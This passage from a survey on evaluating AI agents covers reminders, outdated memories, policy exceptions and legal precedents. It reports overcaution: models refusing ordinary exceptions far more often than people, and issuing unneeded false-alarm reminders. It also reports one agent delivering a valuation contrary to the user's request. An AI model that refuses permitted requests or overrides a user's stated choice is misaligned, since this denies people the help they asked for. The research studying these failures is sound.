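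The benchmark has 1,265 tasks built from 488 situations. Each situation has a plain version and one in which the user makes another request at the crucial moment. Three of the five kinds of situation also have a version in which no reminder is needed, for example because the programmer has already restored the security setting. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each of four models behaved correctly.

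| Model | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, with another request | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

GPT-5.2 almost never misses a plain reminder, but it gives a false alarm in 56% of the cases that need none. On the plain tasks, its recall minus its false-alarm rate is 0.42, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4.1 and 0.55 for Qwen3-235B. These figures are approximate because only some situations have a version without a reminder. GPT-5.2 still ranks first overall, at 83.2%, because 976 of the tasks call for a reminder. A system that always gave the relevant reminder, needed or not, would score 77%, which is higher than every other model in the study. These models are all old by now, but a newer model that issues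 too many reminders would still have an advantage on a test with the same mix of tasks.

A model that fails to give a reminder can usually still recall the relevant information. In conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o answered at least 98% of direct questions about the earlier remark, such as where the cello is. But it gave the reminder unprompted over 90% of the time in the shortest conversations and under 40% of the time in the longest. Testing only what the model remembers would miss this failure.

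Whether the user asked for a reminder also matters. In cases like the cello, GPT-4.1 gave 57% of the necessary reminders when the user had only mentioned the fact and 100% when the user had asked to be reminded. It also gave somewhat more false alarms when asked. Similarity search did poorly, as it did with rules that share few words with a case. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% overall with the whole conversation in its prompt and 51.6% with a search over earlier turns.

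Running this benchmark alongside *The Memory Trap* would cover both kinds of error, but one tests facts and rules within a single conversation, while the other tests permissions and preferences carried into a new one. A model could therefore do well on both by readily using remembered facts and being cautious with remembered permissions. Ruling that out would require using the same note in both kinds of case.

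### Carrying experience from one task to another

Besides notes on what a user said, agents keep records of how they solved a task, and in these records broad lessons can be an advantage. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, gave a coding agent memories from quite different kinds of programming work. GPT-5-mini's average score across six benchmarks was 52.3% without memories, 53.4% with raw records of commands and results, and 56.0% with short general insights that left out the details of the original task.

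This seems to contradict the finding that notes do more harm than transcripts, but the difference probably lies in what the notes leave out. Most of the useful insights concerned working habits, such as writing a small test to check a fix. That advice is sound for almost any program, so leaving out the file names does not make it too broad. In the permission experiment, the notes left out the condition that made the advice safe. A tester has to know whether the missing details were conditions, and cannot tell this from how abstract a note is.

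The transferred memories sometimes made things worse. Kim and colleagues looked at tasks that the agent solved only without them and found three common patterns:

- A memory resembled the task on the surface and led the agent to wrong assumptions.
- A remembered way of checking work gave the agent false confidence in a poor solution.
- The agent followed a familiar good practice even though the task called for something else.

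On three of the benchmarks, a plain similarity search scored 63.0%. Scores were lower when a language model picked the most helpful memories (59.8%) or rewrote them for the task (60.8%).

A drop in performance does not show which kind of mismatch caused it. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in the simulated household ALFWorld. The model completed 72.4% of tasks without retrieved memories, but only 20.1% with full records of earlier successes. The procedures in those records were suitable, but the model was copying commands in an outdated format. Correcting 19 of 877 lines to match the commands that the simulator now accepts raised success to 82.1%, and records that were already in the current format raised it to 79.9%. Shortening the records without correcting them raised success only to 23.1%, so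 their length was not the main problem.

*After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) tests whether an agent's memory of a failed task is more useful when it includes the repair. The agent fails a task, gets feedback from a simulated user, and repairs its work until it passes. It then attempts a related task with a record of the failure alone, a record that includes the repair, or no memory. The table shows how many of 100 related tasks the agent completed when the record was a full history.

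| Type of work | No memory | Failure only | Failure and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance and consulting workflows | 42 | 23 | 67 |
| Banking, law and consulting documents | 47 | 45 | 45 |

On the workflows, adding the repair to the record of the failure let the agent complete 46 tasks that it had failed with the record alone. But it had completed 22 of those 46 without any memory, so there the repair only undid the harm done by the record. Without the no-memory comparison, the repair would have looked almost twice as useful as it was. On the documents, adding the repair did not change the total.

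Zhang and Lin suggest that a repaired solution combines duties that apply to other tasks with choices that may not. In the workflows, the agent learned to open a ticket before acting and close it afterwards, which is right for any customer. In one document task, the user asked for a valuation that treats income as arriving in the middle of each year, but the agent's memory described a full-year method that an earlier user had approved. The agent calculated both figures and reported the full-year one, contrary to the request.

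They propose a follow-up with three arms. All three would use the same lessons from repaired tasks, but with different additions:

1. the lessons unchanged
2. the lessons with a general reminder to check whether they suit the new task
3. the lessons with specific conditions, drawn from the original task, for when each one applies

The second arm matters because specific conditions might help only by making the agent more cautious. Using the same lessons, the test would count both false applications, like the conflict over the valuation, and missed ones, like failing to close tickets. Zhang and Lin have not yet run it. In the earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, adding conditions to skills helped about as often as it hurt, but that experiment had no arm with a general reminder.

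Software can also check the conditions for the agent. Li (2026), in *CAVE-Mem*, describes a system that answers questions about long histories and keeps lessons on how to answer them. One lesson might be to prefer the latest event, which suits a question about where someone lives now but not one about where they lived in 2023. The system first produces an answer without the lesson. It lets the lesson change the answer only if four checks pass:

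- The lesson suits the kind of text.
- The new answer is of the kind that the question asks for.
- The evidence supports the new answer.
- Lessons of this type have helped on other data.

If any check fails, the system keeps its first answer. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, the system scored 60.4 out of 100 on a set of questions about long conversations, compared with 54.5 for the best alternative. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Li does not report how often the checks blocked a lesson that would have helped, or admitted one that did not apply. It is also unclear from the scores how much the checks help. On one set of 128 questions that draw on several documents, the final stage of checking changed no answers, so it cannot have produced the system's 2.2-point lead over the best alternative.

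### Memories that become obsolete without notice

A lesson that fits the user's situation when the agent writes it can stop fitting when the user's life changes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests changes the user never states directly. In one example, the user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an agent planning the week's commute should not suggest the bicycle.

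The benchmark has 400 such scenarios with three questions each. One question asks directly whether the old fact still holds. Another assumes that it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle that the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as planning a commute, that depends on the new fact without mentioning it. In half of the scenarios, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the rest, it concerns a different fact that affects the old one, as with the broken leg.

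The table compares the best ordinary model with CUPMem, a prototype that the researchers built on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

| System and type of change | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on effect | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| CUPMem, same fact | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMem, knock-on effect | 89% | 75% | 43% |

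CUPMem averaged 68.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.2%, and GPT-4o-mini on its own 8.7%. CUPMem selects which old memories to retire as soon as new information arrives, including memories about related facts. This made it much better than Gemini at rejecting false assumptions, but it did worse on ordinary requests, which are probably the most common kind in practice.

LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the newer message for 68% of the ordinary requests and still failed on 79% of those. It kept both the old and new messages in memory and rarely marked the old one as needing an update.

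Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, explain why checking the agent's reply may miss the error. Suppose Petra once lived near the Leeds branch and has since mentioned her new flat in Dublin. If the agent suggests that she drop the kettle off in Leeds on her way home, the reply depends on her old address without stating it. A program that checks each claim in the reply would find no claim about where she lives. In their tests, such checks found at most 38% of the outdated assumptions behind ordinary requests, compared with 44–100% for the other two kinds of question.

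Sun and He's method starts instead by listing the facts about the user that have changed, then checks whether the reply is consistent with each one. It scored 73.6% on the *STALE* questions, compared with 68.6% for their previous version. A version with the same evidence and the same number of model calls, but without the new step, scored 69.2%, so the step accounts for most of the gain. These figures are not directly comparable with Gemini's 55.2%, because Sun and He used a different model to write the replies. The method did not improve results on a harder set of cases.

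All 400 scenarios in *STALE* contain a change, so a fair test also needs old memories that are still valid, such as the address where Ruth has lived for years. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a synthetic set of 530 questions that includes some of these, but only 40 questions involve memories with no conflict. In another 100, a fact changed and then changed back, so the oldest memory is right again and a rule of always trusting the newest change would fail.

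Another 80 questions come in pairs about the same old evidence, one about the present and one about the past. If Ruth had moved, for example, a replacement kettle shouldn't go to her old address, but the agent would still need that address to look for a parcel that went missing before the move. An agent that had deleted the address would get the first question right and the second wrong.

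## Testing exceptions, conditional rules and the purpose of a rule

An exception can override a rule even when the case meets the rule's written condition, as with Samir's clearance kettle. Another rule can change what the first one requires, such as a rule that a manager must approve refunds above £500. Applying a rule can also sometimes defeat its purpose. The shop presumably requires unopened boxes so that it can resell the goods as new. If a customer drops a sealed kettle down the stairs and returns it, the box is still unopened, but the shop cannot resell the kettle as new.

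Policies usually state their exceptions and extra conditions, so a tester can grade answers against the text. They often don't state the purpose of a rule, and researchers disagree about whether a system should act on that purpose.

### Three levels of difficulty

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how well models apply policies whose rules affect one another. They used 1,000 invented conversations between users and a chatbot, on subjects such as privacy and fraud. For each conversation, the model reads a policy and lists every rule that the chatbot broke. Each conversation comes with three versions of the policy:

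- At level 0, the rules are independent. The conversation clearly breaks or respects some of them, while others are on the same topic but nothing in the conversation triggers them.
- Level 1 adds exceptions, which waive a rule or replace it with another requirement, and conditional rules, which make a rule stricter in certain circumstances.
- Level 2 rewrites the policy around an invented regulatory framework with its own vocabulary, so that models cannot rely on what they already know about safety.

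At the refund desk, a level 0 policy might rule out refunds on opened items. Level 1 might add that faulty items are refundable even if opened, and that staff must inspect anything worth over £200 before refunding it. Level 2 would replace "opened" with a made-up term that the policy defines elsewhere.

Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and the models that had not written a given policy voted on the correct answers. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of the results. There is no human score for comparison.

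The table shows how often five of the models listed exactly the right rules, excluding cases a model refused to judge. The last model, from OpenAI, was built for this kind of checking.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

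Part of the drop comes from the length of the policies, which average 16 rules at level 0, 29 at level 1 and 33 at level 2. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get 52% of the 16-rule policies completely right, 31% of the 29-rule ones and 26% of the 33-rule ones. The first two figures are close to GPT-5.5's scores, so its drop at level 1 is not enough to conclude that exceptions are harder than other rules. At level 2, it scores only half of the 26% expected from length alone.

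The kinds of rules that models got wrong are better evidence. At level 0, most errors concerned rules that the conversation clearly broke or followed. At level 1, exceptions became the largest source of errors for most models, even though only about a fifth of the rules were exceptions. At level 2, conditional rules caused more of the errors, especially in weaker models such as Grok 4.3.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 judge one rule at a time, with the related parts of the policy already gathered for it. Its score rose from 35.3% to 51.5% at level 1, but fell to 47.8% at level 0 and 12.1% at level 2. Much of the difficulty at level 1 therefore seems to be working out which exceptions and conditions belong to which rule.

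However, showing a rule on its own can change a model's verdict for other reasons. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models find fewer violations of a rule when they see it among many others. Verdicts changed significantly for 65–79% of the rules, depending on the model. Some of this leniency could be justified, since the other rules may contain an exception. But many of the large changes involved style rules such as "Be warm", where an exception is unlikely.

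### Exceptions triggered by a phrase

Among the GPT-5.5 exception errors that Zhang and colleagues sampled, the most common (43%) was applying an exception whose conditions the case did not meet. Typically, the model applied the exception based on a phrase that suggested it, without accounting for context that ruled it out.

In one example, a user asked a chatbot about moderating videos of exorcisms. The policy restricts giving criteria for what counts as child abuse in religious ceremonies, with an exception for users who ask exclusively about the ethical balance between religious freedom and child welfare. The user asked about that balance at one point, and GPT-5.5 applied the exception. But the user had already asked for step-by-step moderation instructions, and later asked for detailed criteria for abuse.

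Owen's message could cause the same error. Suppose the shop refunds opened goods if they are faulty, and Owen writes that his last kettle was faulty and his new one works but is too loud. The word "faulty" matches the exception, but the exception doesn't apply because the new kettle works. A tester could pair this message with one in which the new kettle is faulty.

Models also overlook qualifiers in ordinary rules. One policy forbids the chatbot from giving exact deletion deadlines for biometric data. GPT-5.5 counted it as a violation when the chatbot suggested deleting the data "after the event, perhaps".

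The errors with conditional rules are partly errors in reporting which rule was broken. GPT-5.5 wrongly listed conditional rules as broken in 2% of cases at level 1 and 26% at level 2. In one conversation, two conditional rules made rule 16 stricter. The correct answer listed only rule 16, but GPT-5.5 also listed the two conditional rules. At a refund desk, this would put extra rule numbers in the log but would not change who gets a refund.

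A separate score for exceptions would make such failures easier to find. *AdaGuard* (2026), a study of models that check conversations against policies, grades exceptions separately from the policy's overall scope. It gives full marks for exceptions when a policy has none, so a tester should average that score only over policies that have exceptions.

### One cent over the limit

Marking is harder when the policy contains no exception but most people would make one. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) gave people and models ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and six versions of a case that breaks it. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10. The cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version, and the participant has to say whether to buy it.

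The study tested 303 people in the United States and 13 models. It first appeared in March 2025, and its April 2026 revision covers models from OpenAI (including GPT-4o and o1), Meta, Google (Gemini 2.5) and Anthropic (up to Claude Opus 4). Newer models have since replaced all of them.

At $10.01, 92.3% of people bought the flour. Most people (72.7%) also accepted the return of a shirt that had arrived torn, although the shop's policy required returns to be in original condition. Their answers depended on how far a request exceeded the limit. When a pizza shop delivered only within 10 miles, 90.6% refused an order from 15 miles beyond the limit, but only 40.4% refused one from a hundredth of a mile beyond it.

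The models usually refused regardless of the margin. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and margin, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48. Prompting made little difference. When DiSorbo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason as a consequentialist, it still refused to buy the flour at $10.01, on the grounds that the friend might be upset.

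Further training on people's answers (fine-tuning) worked better. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's refusal rate and people's.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

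DiSorbo and colleagues stress the value of explanations, but Gemini did slightly better without them. The GPT-4o figures also cover different sets of scenarios, because OpenAI's platform rejected much of the training data. The last row is stronger evidence because it shows that models trained on one scenario became more like people in others. Their refusals also followed people's responses to the different margins, so they had not simply learned to say yes more often.

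A drawback of the measure is that it compares refusal rates, not individual decisions. For the pizza order just outside the limit, a model that refused 40% of identical orders at random would match people almost perfectly. A model that always delivered would be 40 percentage points off, yet most shops would prefer it because it treats customers alike.

*From Literal to Liberal* (Khan, 2025) retested GPT-4o on 20 new scenarios. Without special prompting, the model gave the answer Khan considered human-aligned in 16 of them (80%). When told to identify the user's goal and decide whether the rule was a hard constraint or a soft guideline, it did so in 19 (95%). In the remaining scenario, a user asked a home assistant to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance, and the model refused. Khan's answer key counted compliance as correct, but Khan praised the refusal as the more desirable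 behaviour, so agreement with the key is weak evidence of good judgment.

### The text of a rule and its purpose

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked whether someone had broken a rule, not whether to make an exception. Their scenarios vary the rule's text and its purpose separately. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. The table shows the four combinations for this rule, with equivalents for the shop that wants to resell returned goods as new.

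| Breaks the text? | Frustrates the purpose? | Restaurant | Refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A customer brings a noisy dog | The kettle is opened and used |
| Yes | No | A disabled customer brings a well-behaved service dog | The customer cut the tape but never took the kettle out |
| No | Yes | A customer brings a squawking parrot | The box is sealed but the kettle inside is smashed |
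| No | No | A customer brings a friend | The box is sealed and the kettle is undamaged |

A model that applied only the rule's text would object to the service dog and allow the parrot, while one that applied only the rule's purpose would do the opposite.

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, rated how far they agreed that the person broke the rule, on a seven-point scale. Earlier versions of the scenarios were online, so the models might have memorised how people respond to them. To address this, the researchers wrote matching versions after the models' training cutoffs and gave each participant either the old set or the new one.

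A rule's text and purpose both affected the ratings of people and of every model, in both the old and new scenarios. Breaking the text raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points in the old scenarios and 2.8 in the new ones. The researchers had not expected this difference, but the text also had less effect on all four models' ratings in the new scenarios. Repeating memorised ratings would not explain the models' shift in the same direction as people's.

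However, the new scenarios closely resemble the old ones. "No Dogs Permitted" became "Dogs are forbidden", the guide dog became a service dog, and a monkey became a parrot. These changes guard well against memorised wording but less well against a memorised pattern, such as the familiar idea that bans on dogs do not cover guide dogs. The experiment also used only four rules.

Another experiment tested more directly whether models imitate people. In earlier research, people who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to a rule's purpose than people who had to wait 15 seconds. Telling a model that it has four seconds doesn't change how long it computes, so a model that then gives more weight to purpose may be copying human behaviour. The instruction didn't have this effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. It did on two smaller, more recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, although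 the effect varied with the wording of the prompt.

Nunes and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on published scenarios. These models still responded to both the rule's text and its purpose at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Sonnet 5 gave the text somewhat less weight at higher effort.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the strictness that DiSorbo and colleagues found, because judging that someone broke a rule is different from deciding, on a shop's behalf, to waive it. The models that refused to buy the flour may have understood why the limit existed and still treated it as binding. Asking one model to make both judgments about the same cases would show whether its strictness comes from misunderstanding the rule or from caution about its own authority.

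### Whether strict compliance counts as correct

Suppose a customer brings back an unopened kettle on day 31 because a flood closed the shop on day 30. Most people would probably give the refund, but the written 30-day limit does not allow it.

One argument for refusing is that the shop gave its agent a limit and no discretion to waive it. The agent does not know why the owner chose 30 days, and it might repeat an unwise exception for thousands of customers. Customers could also learn which stories get them a refund. An argument for paying comes from DiSorbo and colleagues, who argue that no policy can anticipate every situation, so someone has to use judgment in unforeseen cases. On this view, an agent that refuses has misapplied the rule, because the owner never meant it to cover a day when nobody could return anything.

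The two sides can agree on the rule's wording and purpose. They disagree about whether the agent may act on the purpose when it conflicts with the wording, and reading the rule more carefully will not settle that.

Many tests require agents to follow rules strictly. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that τ-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents, treats the policy as authoritative, so any departure from it is an error. An auditing prompt in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) is stricter, counting any step as a violation unless the policy states or necessarily implies it. Under the grading scheme in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), an agent that breaks a clear rule after a user pushes for an exception counts as having given in to persuasion.

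*Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules, records whether a model treats a rule's authority as an open question. This includes considering whether the user's circumstances warrant an exception. A model can treat the rule's authority as open and still decide to follow the rule.

The agent that pays on day 31 would therefore fail a strict test, while the agent that refuses would look too rigid compared with people. Either score is hard to interpret unless the tester states which standard was used.

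DiSorbo and colleagues accept that rigid compliance may be preferable when exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. But they rarely specify in their scenarios how much discretion the decision-maker has. Only the late-essay scenario explicitly rules out exceptions, and its decision-maker is the professor who set the deadline. In the flour scenario, the shopper is following a limit set by a friend, but can't phone the friend to ask because the only possible answers are yes and no.

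Human graders also need to know the standard. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had people label whether customer-service agents had complied with policy. Their raw agreement was between 65% and 74%, and the labels converged only after the study explicitly narrowed the criterion to outcomes. None of the automated graders matched the labels as well as always answering "compliant" would have.

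A tester can examine how an agent uses discretion without deciding which side is right. One version of the policy could let staff extend the 30 days by up to three days for good cause, and another could forbid all extensions. The tester would present the same day 31 request under both versions, and the agent could pay, refuse or ask a manager. An agent that pays under both versions ignores the limits of its authority, while one that always refuses fails to use the discretion that the first version gives it.

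### Writing out where a rule stops

Rule-writers can prevent some of these disputes by stating which cases a rule covers. Beno tested 23 models in software that checks coding agents' actions. With rules that included examples and counterexamples, all 23 caught more hazards, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 raised fewer false alarms.

The rule on permanent deletion shows what the longer text adds. Its one-sentence definition covers permanently deleting or clearing files and data instead of moving them to a recoverable trash. The examples specify that removing a file counts even if a comment calls it safe or the software can regenerate it. The counterexamples exclude trial runs, which delete nothing, and commands that delete version-control branches, which other rules cover. A model that saw only the definition could reasonably have ignored the removal of disposable files, since losing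 them does little harm, or flagged the deletion of a branch.

The answer key followed the fuller boundaries in both conditions, so models with only the short definition were graded on boundaries they had not been given. Beno acknowledges that some of their misses may be defensible, narrower readings of the rule. The improvement therefore partly reflects how much the short rules left out, not only how well the models apply a complete rule.

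The added boundaries seem to matter more than their format, at least for strong models. Three strong models kept their gains when Beno presented the same information as prose instead of lists. Replacing the names of commands and tools with general descriptions changed the hazard detection of the ten strongest models by at most half a point. Six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points, which suggests they relied partly on matching names.

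The improvement also carried over to 16 new scenarios, where 22 of the 23 models caught more hazards and 21 interrupted fewer harmless actions. Clef Flash, one of the exceptions, caught 69.7% of hazards instead of 50.1% but interrupted 7 of 60 harmless actions instead of 3.

Clearer wording can also help when several rules apply at once. In Diao and colleagues' test of business guidelines, the hardest of the seven categories involves calculating prices under coupon rules that restrict one another. GPT-4o got 13.5% of these tasks right with the guidelines. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, did best at 65.4%. The researchers examined 15 of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers and found logical mistakes in 13, often when the model had to handle several kinds of coupon restriction.

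When the researchers rewrote the coupon rules as equivalent mathematical expressions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose to 86.5%. Changing the order of the rules made no difference. Converting the rules into Python programs cut accuracy to 30.3%. The researchers wrote the mathematical expressions by hand but used GPT-4o to write the programs, so errors in the programs could account for some of the drop.

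Diao and colleagues apply the strict standard that a guideline takes precedence over the model's common sense. Some of their tasks test this better than others. With the guidelines, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.8% in deciding whether product listings match, and from 69.0% to 82.8% in summarising. In detecting made-up statements, it rose only from 94.1% to 94.9%, so common sense was nearly always enough without the guidelines. To find out whether a model puts the guideline first, a tester needs cases where the guideline and common sense lead to different answers.

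## Testing how past cases are used as precedents

Besides its written policy, a shop may keep a record of earlier refund decisions and let its AI system look up similar ones. Suppose a manager gave Tess a full refund when she returned an opened kettle after 12 days because the lid leaked. Owen now wants a refund for a kettle he also bought 12 days ago and opened, but his works and he just finds it too loud. A search for similar cases would probably return Tess's. Her record includes the facts and the outcome but, unlike a rule, doesn't state the condition for a refund, so the system has to work out which facts led to it. If it concludes that the shop refunds opened kettles after 12 days, it will refund Owen by mistake.

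Lawyers in common-law countries such as England and the United States constantly deal with the question of whether an earlier case fits the current one, because courts there have to follow earlier decisions in similar cases. A lawyer who wants to avoid a precedent looks for a difference between the two cases that justifies another outcome. Researchers in AI and law have a formal method for finding such differences.

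### Distinctions

The method describes each case by its *factors*, which are typical fact patterns that favour one side. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, write a case as a set of factors *F* and a winner *o*. To compare a new case with factors *F*₁ to a precedent (*F*₂, *o*₂), they call a factor a *distinction* if it meets one of two conditions:

- It is in *F*₂ but not in *F*₁, and it favours the precedent's winner.
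- It is in *F*₁ but not in *F*₂, and it favours the precedent's loser.

Either kind weakens the argument for deciding the new case the same way. The leak is a distinction because it favoured Tess, who got her refund, and Owen's kettle has no leak.

Zhang and colleagues' worked example comes from American trade-secret law. In the precedent, a company sued a former employee for taking its secrets and lost because it had no security measures. In the new case, another company without security measures sues a former employee. This company had also waived its confidentiality agreement, but the employee knew the information was confidential.

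| Factor | Favours | In the precedent? | In the new case? | Distinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security measures | Employee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee knew the information was confidential | Company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company waived confidentiality | Employee | No | Yes | No |

A tester cannot just count the differences between the cases, because a difference can strengthen the argument for the same outcome. The waiver appears only in the new case, but it helps the employee's side, which won in the precedent.

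Some distinctions also matter more than others. Zhang and colleagues arrange factors in a hierarchy, in which factors support broader concerns and those concerns bear on legal issues. For example, the employee's knowledge supports the claim that the employee had notice of confidentiality, which bears on whether there was a confidential relationship. A lawyer can *emphasise* a distinction if the other case has no factor supporting the same side on one of these points. The opponent can *downplay* it if the other case has a different factor that does. A distinction is *significant* if it can be emphasised but not downplayed.

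The employee's knowledge matters because nothing in the precedent suggested that the first employee had notice. If the first employee had received a written warning about confidentiality, the defence could have argued that the two cases were alike on this point.

### Three tasks of increasing difficulty

Zhang and colleagues tested six models from 2025 on three tasks, each with 253 invented pairs of cases. The models had to list all distinctions, then judge whether one given distinction could be emphasised or downplayed, and finally list all the significant distinctions. A program produced the answer key by applying the definitions.

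| Model | All distinctions | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

The last task gives credit only for a completely correct list, which accounts for part of the drop. One pair that Zhang and colleagues discuss in detail has four distinctions. A model that judged each one correctly 78.7% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right 38% of the time, which is close to the 34% Qwen3 scored with reasoning. The same calculation gives 72% for GPT-5, far above its actual 23%. GPT-5 therefore seems to have had trouble combining the steps, while Qwen3's drop may mostly reflect the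 stricter marking.

The perfect scores on the first task are less impressive than they look, because the models were given the factors and told which side each one favours. A refund system would first have to identify the factors in a customer's message. Some factors have similar definitions. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* gives the example of one factor for information that someone *could* obtain by reverse engineering (taking the product apart to see how it works) and another for a defendant who did so.

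In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court decisions, models read a description of the facts and judge whether a list of retrieved cases is the right one. Many of the 13 models struggled. The wrong options came from unrelated cases, so they should be easier to reject than near misses like Tess's.

### When a precedent settles the answer

The factor method goes back to HYPO, an influential program by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley that compared legal cases and generated arguments from hypothetical ones. Its successor, CATO, added the hierarchy. Vincent Aleven described CATO in a 1997 thesis on teaching legal argument. Ashley also co-wrote *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*.

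The philosopher John Horty asked when a precedent leaves a court no choice. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) summarises one of his answers, the *result model*. Under this model, a new case must have the same outcome as the precedent if it has every factor that favoured the precedent's winner and no additional factors favouring the side that lost the precedent. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty argues that courts are best thought of as building up an order of priority among reasons, rather than as making and changing rules. On this view, Tess's refund would establish that a leak outweighs an opened box.

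A tester can use the result model to decide which cases to grade against a precedent. If there are no distinctions between the precedent and the new case, a system that departs from the precedent is wrong. Otherwise, the precedent alone does not determine the answer, and the tester needs the written policy or another precedent.

Two precedents can also require opposite outcomes in a new case. In an example from Di Florio and colleagues, the plaintiff won the first case because of security measures, even though the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders and the product could be reverse-engineered. The defendant won the second case, where the product could also be reverse-engineered, even though the plaintiff had taken security measures and the defendant had used deception. A third case combines security measures, deception, disclosure to outsiders and a product open to reverse engineering.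 It is at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first case and at least as strong for the defendant as the second. Comparing facts cannot resolve this conflict, so courts also consider who decided each precedent and when.

### Precedents from another court or an earlier time

Di Florio and colleagues model the civil courts of England and Wales. The Supreme Court's decisions bind the courts below it, Court of Appeal decisions bind the High Court, and county court decisions bind no court. So even if a county court decision matches a new case on every factor, the High Court can decide the new case differently.

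A binding decision can also lose its force if a court with the power to do so later *overrules* it, or if the court that made it disregarded a precedent it had to follow. If the overruling court made that mistake, the older decision regains its force. A tester may therefore have to trace a chain of decisions to label a single precedent correctly.

Rules on precedent differ between countries. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list questions that a system would have to settle, such as whether the highest court must follow its own precedents. They also note that a precedent can be persuasive without being binding. For example, a refund system in Leeds could reasonably consider how a clerk in Dublin handled an identical kettle, but it should not treat that decision as binding.

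A similarity search does not detect whether a precedent still stands. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) explains that later legal events determine this and can leave the decision's text unchanged. An overruled precedent therefore gets the same similarity score as before. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that appeal courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. The developers of the system it describes considered case-law search too unreliable without information about overturned cases, so they chose to search earlier briefs and internal documents, some of which contain alerts about such cases.

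A system could instead read the later rulings. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named every overruled case in 73.3% of 236 items, and GPT-5 did so in 71.2%. Some answers named a case that the ruling mentioned but did not overrule. When asked whether the ruling had overruled a particular case, GPT-5 answered correctly 75.4% of the time and Gemini 42.4%. Gemini's score was lower mostly because it often answered "unknown".

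The right answer to that question was always yes, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. As a control, the researchers asked whether the older case had overruled the newer one, and both models always answered no. But a model could have answered this from the dates alone. A better control would be to ask about a case that the ruling discusses but does not overrule.

*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models can tell how a later court treated a precedent, for example by overruling it, criticising it, or distinguishing it as not applying to new facts. On 239 citations sorted into five broad categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 79.1%. Always choosing "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the citations. Gemini also missed 9 of the 30 precedents that courts had invalidated,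 which is the most dangerous error for a lawyer relying on those precedents.

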